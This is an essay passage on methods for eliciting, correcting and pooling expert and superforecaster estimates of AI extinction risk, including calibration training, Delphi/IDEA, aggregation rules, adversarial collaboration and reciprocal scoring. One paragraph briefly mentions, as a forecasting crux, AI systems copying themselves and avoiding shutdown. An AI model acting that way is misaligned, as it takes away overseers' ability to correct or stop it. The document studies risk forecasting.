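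This kind of feedback is too slow for very small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster says 0.1% whenever the true chance is 1%. After 300 such questions, there is still a 5% chance that none of the events has happened, and if one or two have, the forecaster could attribute them to bad luck.

The best-known training module for forecasters came from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The module took less than an hour and covered skills such as finding comparable past cases, updating on news and reviewing mistakes. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared people who took it with a control group over four years. The trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better.

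That is a good improvement for an hour's work, but it is small compared with the disagreements over P(doom). If a forecaster's average squared error is 0.20, a 10% improvement reduces it to 0.18. The differences that matter for extinction also barely affect the Brier score. If humanity survives to 2100, the XPT experts' 3% will have a squared error of 0.0009, and the superforecasters' 0.38% about 0.00001. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent average over hundreds of questions without being able to tell a 3% risk from a 0.38% risk.

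### Warnings and opposites

Telling people about a bias is easier than training them, but it often fails. In 1996 the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues warned participants that a number they had seen might influence their answers, and it influenced them anyway. In a 1984 experiment by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, people read conflicting studies of the death penalty and rated the ones that supported their own side as better. Asking them to be as objective and unbiased as possible made little difference, presumably because most thought they already were. Similarly, few of the weather forecasters in Liefgreen's study seemed to know that severity affected their warnings.

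Lord and colleagues did find an instruction that greatly reduced the bias. They told another group to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

Someone whose P(doom) rises after an impressive AI release can likewise ask whether they would have lowered it after a disappointing one. If not, they are breaking the no-drift rule. A sceptic who becomes more relaxed after every disappointing release should ask whether an impressive one would have made them more worried.

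Another version of the method asks people to list reasons why they might be wrong, but long lists can backfire. In 2002 the psychologists Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found that people who had to think of ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the real outcome had been likely, apparently because ten were so hard to find. A pessimist who struggles to list ten ways for humanity to survive may likewise become gloomier. When alternatives are easy to imagine, people can give them too much weight. Tetlock found this when experts explored so many futures for Canada that the probabilities they assigned added up to 158%. Asking for two or three reasons on each side, then checking that the probabilities add up to 100%, would avoid both problems, although none of these experiments involved estimates of AI risk.

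### Base rates that disagree

Forecasters can also protect themselves from vivid stories by starting with a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace gives an event that has not happened in *n* trials a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one. Modern humans have survived for roughly 3,000 centuries, so the rule would put the risk of extinction at about 0.03% per century.

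However, past centuries may be the wrong comparison. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed strongly about AI. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from what often happens to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrives. The Americas and Australia lost most of their large mammals after humans reached them, and using that as a base rate would put the risk above 50%.

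Those two starting points differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and later adjustments are unlikely to matter as much. Base rates work well when people agree on what counts as a similar case. With AI, much of the disagreement is about which precedent to use, and someone's fears or hopes can influence that choice as easily as they can influence a guess.

### Adjusting the answers afterwards

Statistical recalibration corrects the forecasts without trying to change the forecaster. If the events someone puts at 70% happen 80% of the time, an analyst can read their 70% as 80%. A common formula raises the odds to a power *k*:

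adjusted odds = (stated odds)ᵏ

The formula pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100% when *k* is above 1, and towards 50% when *k* is below 1. The Good Judgment Project found values above 1 useful because its averaged forecasts were too close to 50%.

| Stated probability | Adjusted with *k* = 0.5 | Adjusted with *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 19% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 33% | 6% |

Analysts choose *k* by finding the value that would have worked best on past questions. There are no resolved questions about human extinction, and a value that suits elections may be badly wrong for extinction. Estimates need a *k* above 1 if people write 1% when they mean "practically never", but a *k* below 1 if researchers say 5% because 20% would sound hysterical. Anyone who recalibrates a P(doom) must therefore already have a view about which way it is distorted.

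### Separate estimates before discussion

One way to prevent information cascades is to collect everyone's estimate before they hear anyone else's. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions and showed some of them other people's answers. Those students' estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group, and the students grew more confident.

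Delphi studies, such as Saeri and colleagues' survey of AI risks, reduce this problem by keeping answers anonymous, so that a participant's reputation doesn't give their arguments extra weight. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Delphi groups did not consistently beat other structured methods.

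The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi that adds open discussion. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how SaferAI, a research organisation, uses it to estimate how much AI adds to the damage from cyberattacks. The name stands for its four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert works alone. For every quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits.
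2. **Discuss.** The experts compare their estimates, while superforecasters question them about their reasons.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert makes a second estimate.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine only the second estimates.

In a typical question, experts estimate how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in developing a certain piece of malware if it had an AI model that could solve programming tasks up to a given difficulty. They answer for about five levels of difficulty. Before answering, they get base rates, incident reports and some simple calibration exercises. A single risk model can take them up to a month of part-time work.

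Asking people for upper and lower limits before their best guess is supposed to reduce overconfidence by making them consider how wrong they could be. Organisers also need to know whether experts accept whatever figures they are given. Murray and colleagues tested this by sending a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities with explanations, three of which they had falsified. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, in a field with many past cases for comparison, and a false figure for the chance of losing control of AI would be much harder to spot.

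The method is also weakest for the rare, extreme events that P(doom) is about. Murray and colleagues say their estimates describe uncertainty about the average, so they probably understate the total risk when such events cause most of the harm. They recommend modelling those events separately. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report after a workshop with 22 experts that AI risk modelling has no agreed state of the art, even though the European Union's code of practice tells AI companies to use it. One obstacle they list is the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts.

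To save time, SaferAI also had a language model simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. In at least one comparison, the model rated AI's usefulness to attackers lower than the human experts did. Five simulated experts from the same model are likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people who worked separately.

### Combining the numbers

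The rule for combining a group's estimates can matter more than anything the group discussed. If five people put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%, the mean is 15.2% and the median is 5%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 4%. It is calculated by converting each probability to odds, multiplying the five odds together, taking the fifth root and converting the result back to a probability.

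| Change to the group | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 5% | 4.0% |
| The lowest estimate falls to one in a million | 15.2% | 5% | 1.0% |
| The highest estimate rises to 99% | 25.0% | 5% | 9.6% |

As in AI Impacts' survey, the highest answers dominate the mean. The geometric mean is sensitive to both extremes, and a single answer of exactly zero makes it zero. Only the median is unaffected by how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, which makes it the safest choice if a few people are exaggerating to make a point. But it would also fail to reflect the concern of one person who had found a real reason for alarm. The mean is well justified when each of the five is equally likely to have the right figure, because it is then the group's best single probability.

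There is good evidence that pooling forecasts improves accuracy on questions with known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, taking the median of the XPT participants' forecasts improved accuracy on the resolved questions by about one standard deviation. If accuracy follows a bell curve, that is like moving from the middle of the group to the top sixth. The gap between the tournament's most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, so pooling helped far more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. However, the pooled forecasts did not beat simply extrapolating the current trend.

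Pooling works because individual errors cancel out. It can't remove an error that everyone shares. If each person's estimate has an error in common with the others plus an independent one of their own, the average of *n* estimates has

expected squared error = (shared error)² + (typical individual error)² / *n*

Suppose dread makes everyone in a group estimate three percentage points too high, and each person also has an individual error of about ten points. A single estimate will typically be off by 10.4 points, the average of 25 by 3.6 and the average of a thousand by 3.0. Recruiting more people from the same community reduces the effect of individual errors, but the shared three-point error remains.

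### Eight weeks of argument

People may discover an error they share when they meet others who don't make it. After the XPT's groups failed to persuade each other, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive debate, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly why they disagree. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven worried experts spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing, partly over video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

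| | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics' odds of catastrophe rose by about a fifth, and the worried experts' odds fell by a quarter. These changes are similar in proportion, although at first sight only the worried experts seem to have moved. The worried experts' odds were still about 210 times the sceptics' at the end, down from about 330 times at the start.

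The debate may not have caused even this much movement. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they had heard. The organisers also chose people for their strong disagreement, and people with extreme answers tend to give slightly less extreme ones when asked again. A comparison group that answered twice without debating would have shown how much answers change without a debate.

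The collaboration was more successful at locating the disagreement. The two sides had similar expectations of AI over the next thousand years, and almost all participants expected powerful AI this century, meaning AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work. The sides disagreed about how long it would then take AI to surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill all humans, and how well society would respond.

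Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration, while the worried experts would be reassured if years passed without one. But the organisers expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap between typical members of the two groups by only about 1.2 points. Questions about economic effects and most measures of AI progress were even weaker cruxes.

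Another informative question was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds. Being influenced by this could be reasonable, since peers may notice evidence the participant has missed. It could also be conformity, in which case a debate between individuals was bound to have trouble changing minds, because each participant was waiting for peers outside the debate to change theirs first.

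The institute concluded that a lack of effort or understanding probably didn't explain the stalemate, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader of its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the sceptics' summary of the worried group's position left out the claim that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The worried group had begun its own summary with that claim. The sceptics may therefore have understood the individual arguments but missed the assumption that made them seem compelling, which is the same assumption that divides Soares and Carlsmith.

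Another reader thought the result should count heavily against the worried side. This reader reasoned that if a long argument can't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it is probably not a good argument, and that people who believe they are saving the world have more to lose by changing their minds. The point about motives is fair, but superforecasters have since turned out to be worse than experts at predicting AI progress, so their resistance is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2023.

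### Paying people to predict each other

Forecasters who will never learn whether they were right have little reason to work hard or avoid dramatic answers. Reciprocal scoring, used in the XPT, rewards them for predicting one another's answers, which are available within days even if the question concerns 2100.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of the method, with usable answers from 1,284 of about 1,500 members of the public. In early June 2021, participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups and offered each group five prizes of $100. In one group the prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the truth, in another to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and in the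 third to people drawn at random.

Each incentive improved accuracy by about 0.2 standard deviations. When the researchers also scored how well people had expressed their uncertainty, the group paid for accuracy did slightly better than the group paid for matching the superforecasters. The superforecasters did better than both groups on the main measure, but they spent over two hours on the survey, compared with about 40 minutes for the other groups.

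This may not carry over to estimates of extinction. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy on questions that would soon resolve, so anyone trying to match them had an incentive to look for the truth. Two groups predicting each other's estimates for 2100 don't have that incentive.

The researchers illustrate the danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, do a quick search and say 100 million, or do nothing and say zero. Once they agree on any of these answers, none gains by changing alone. If everyone knows that Anna always does the research and that research leads to the same answer, Bob and Charlie have to do it too. The method therefore depends on recruiting people like Anna.

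Even conscientious people may shade their answers. In the researchers' model, a forecaster cares partly about the truth and partly about the prize, and the best answer is a weighted average:

answer = (*a* × own estimate + *b* × expected estimate of others) / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is how much the forecaster cares about the truth and *b* is how much the prize matters to them. Someone who believes the risk is 10% but expects others to say 1% should answer 5.5% if *a* and *b* are equal, and 2.8% if the prize matters four times as much. Someone in a frightened group who believes the risk is 0.1% has the same incentive to raise their answer. This does no harm in the model, because the model assumes that everyone's information is unbiased and that nobody expects anyone else to be wrong. But if a community shares a distortion, the prize rewards people for reproducing it.

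The method can also penalize forecasters for using information that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues consider a forecaster who has read a useful article that others may have missed. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that nobody finds it is only 0.5%, so the forecaster should use it. But an employee who has seen alarming or reassuring test results for an unreleased AI model knows that the other team can't find them, and would score best by forecasting as if the tests had never happened.

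In their later proposals on existential risk, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They call measures based on such agreement a silver standard and want to check them against real outcomes wherever possible. The XPT avoided part of the problem by asking participants separately for their own beliefs.

### Very small probabilities

The drop in the public's estimate from 2% to 1 in 30 million showed that people need help with small numbers. In 2023, Morris described several ideas for helping them. In one, forecasters would say whether extinction is more or less likely than a known risk, such as being struck by lightning. This method is borrowed from experiments on the senses, in which people compare a sound or a weight with a reference instead of measuring it. The institute also planned to test whether people's judgements of tiny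 probabilities contradict one another, and how accurate those judgements are in simulated worlds where the researchers set the true chances.

A reader, Stan Pinsent, suggested having people first choose a range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. Pinsent also proposed showing people what their answers imply. For example, someone who puts extinction from AI at 2% and extinction from all causes at 2.1% could be asked whether they really think AI accounts for about 95% of the danger.

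These methods can help people notice a mistake, but they don't show which answer is wrong. Comparison with known risks could also introduce a new anchor, so it would be sensible to use both common and rare risks and to keep an answer only if people still hold it after both comparisons.

The choice of scoring rule also affects how heavily forecasters are penalized for underestimating extreme risks. Suppose an event happens that one forecaster had put at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million. Their Brier scores are almost identical, at 0.998 and 1.000, but their logarithmic scores are −6.9 and −13.8, so the second forecaster's penalty is twice as large. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore prefer the logarithmic rule for extreme risks. They reject a rule that would penalize underestimates more than overestimates, because they think forecasters should report what they believe and policymakers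 should decide how cautious to be.

Even a rule that should reward honesty may not do so in practice. In 2022 David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson showed that a widely used rule led people to misreport their beliefs, typically by moving their estimates towards the middle of the scale, which means overstating the chance of unlikely events. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new test that uses predictions about the UK National Lottery. Lotteries suit this test because researchers can calculate the correct probability of even extremely unlikely outcomes, such as matching all six numbers (1 in 45 million).

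In its 2025 report on the XPT's resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute still listed methods for low-probability forecasts as future work. Until results from that work appear, the safest practice is to ask for estimates in at least two formats and publish all the answers.

### Questions that resolve sooner

Instead of improving a guess about 2100, forecasters can look for events in the next few years that ought to change it. This targets the lack of feedback that lets both fear and complacency go uncorrected. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose a measure of how useful such an indicator would be:

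evidence ratio = difference between the average forecasts if the event does and doesn't happen / average spread of forecasts within each case

Suppose forecasters would put the chance of catastrophe at 12% on average if AI passes a certain test by 2030 and at 4% if it doesn't, with a spread of four percentage points in each case. The ratio of the difference to the spread is 8/4 = 2, ignoring the small constant added to the denominator so that it can't be zero. The ratio should be close to zero for a question about who wins baseball's World Series.

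A high ratio shows only that forecasters expect to learn from the event. The event may still be uninformative, because people who share a mistaken theory will agree on the wrong indicators. An indicator also can't settle an argument if both sides predict the same result. Morris notes that this happened with many of the XPT's short-range questions, on which experts and superforecasters agreed while disagreeing strongly about extinction. The cruxes from the adversarial collaboration were an attempt to do better, but even the best were expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

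### Anonymity and trusted readers

Training and scoring can't help if people know what they believe but won't say it. Survey researchers address this with randomised response, in which each person privately flips a coin. On heads they answer "yes" whatever the truth, and on tails they answer honestly. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but the surveyors can still estimate the group's true rate from the total. Suppose 65% of a company's researchers answer "yes" when asked whether their P(doom) is above 10%. About 50 percentage points of that come from the coin. The other 15 come from the half who answered honestly, so about 30% of the researchers are above 10%.

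A 2005 meta-analysis found that the technique gives more accurate answers on sensitive subjects than direct questions do, although many people still hide the truth. It is also less precise. With 400 respondents, the margin of error in this example would be about twice that of a direct question.

To measure signalling about AI, researchers could randomly assign half of a group to give a P(doom) under their own names and the other half to give one anonymously. Lower estimates from the named half would mean that people tone down their fears in public, and higher ones that they exaggerate them. Neither AI Impacts' surveys nor Kestin and Soares's poll included this comparison. Researchers could also vary the audience, since someone who works on AI might lower the number for journalists and raise it for colleagues.

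Dangerous arguments need a different method, because an anonymous author can still spread them. A small panel of trusted readers could study an argument in private and publish only how far it moved their estimates. Outsiders would learn how strong the argument is without learning its content. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest something similar for disputes over what researchers should publish. Each side would predict how an ideal panel of truth-seeking scientists would judge the danger, so that they could separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. The proposal was not accompanied by a trial.

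Researchers could test a panel safely with arguments that are already public but unfamiliar to most people. The panel would report how much each argument changed its members' views, and a larger group would then read the same arguments. If the two groups' views changed by similar amounts, outsiders would have some reason to trust the panel's reports on arguments they can't see. The researchers could also slip in a few bad arguments, much as SaferAI slipped false figures into its expert's list. Half of the panel should be sceptics, since a panel made up only of people who are already frightened might find every frightening argument convincing.

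### Results by method

| Method | Distortion it targets | Effect found | Tested on rare or unresolvable events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration training | Overconfidence | Large, but limited carry-over to other tasks | No |
| Good Judgment Project module | Several poor forecasting habits | Brier scores 6% to 11% better | No |
| Considering the opposite | One-sided reading of evidence | Greatly reduced bias, while a plea for objectivity did little | No |
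| Statistical recalibration | Forecasts that are too timid or too bold | Depends on past results | No, there is nothing to fit it to |
| Delphi | Copying and deference | Beat simple averaging in 12 of 16 studies | Used for AI risks, accuracy unknown |
| Median pooling | Individual error | About one standard deviation in the XPT | Used for extinction, accuracy unknown |
| Adversarial collaboration | Isolation from opposing arguments | Medians moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and from 25% to 20% | Yes |
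| Reciprocal scoring | Lack of feedback | About 0.2 standard deviations better than no incentive | Used in the XPT, accuracy unknown |
| Odds and known rare risks | Anchors and floors | Public estimate of AI extinction fell 600,000-fold | Yes, but the right answer is unknown |
| Early indicators | Lack of feedback | A top question should close about 5% of the gap | Yes, with results due by 2030 |
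| Randomised response | Taboo and signalling | More accurate answers on sensitive subjects | No |
| Trusted readers | Secrecy about dangerous arguments | Not measured | Proposal only |
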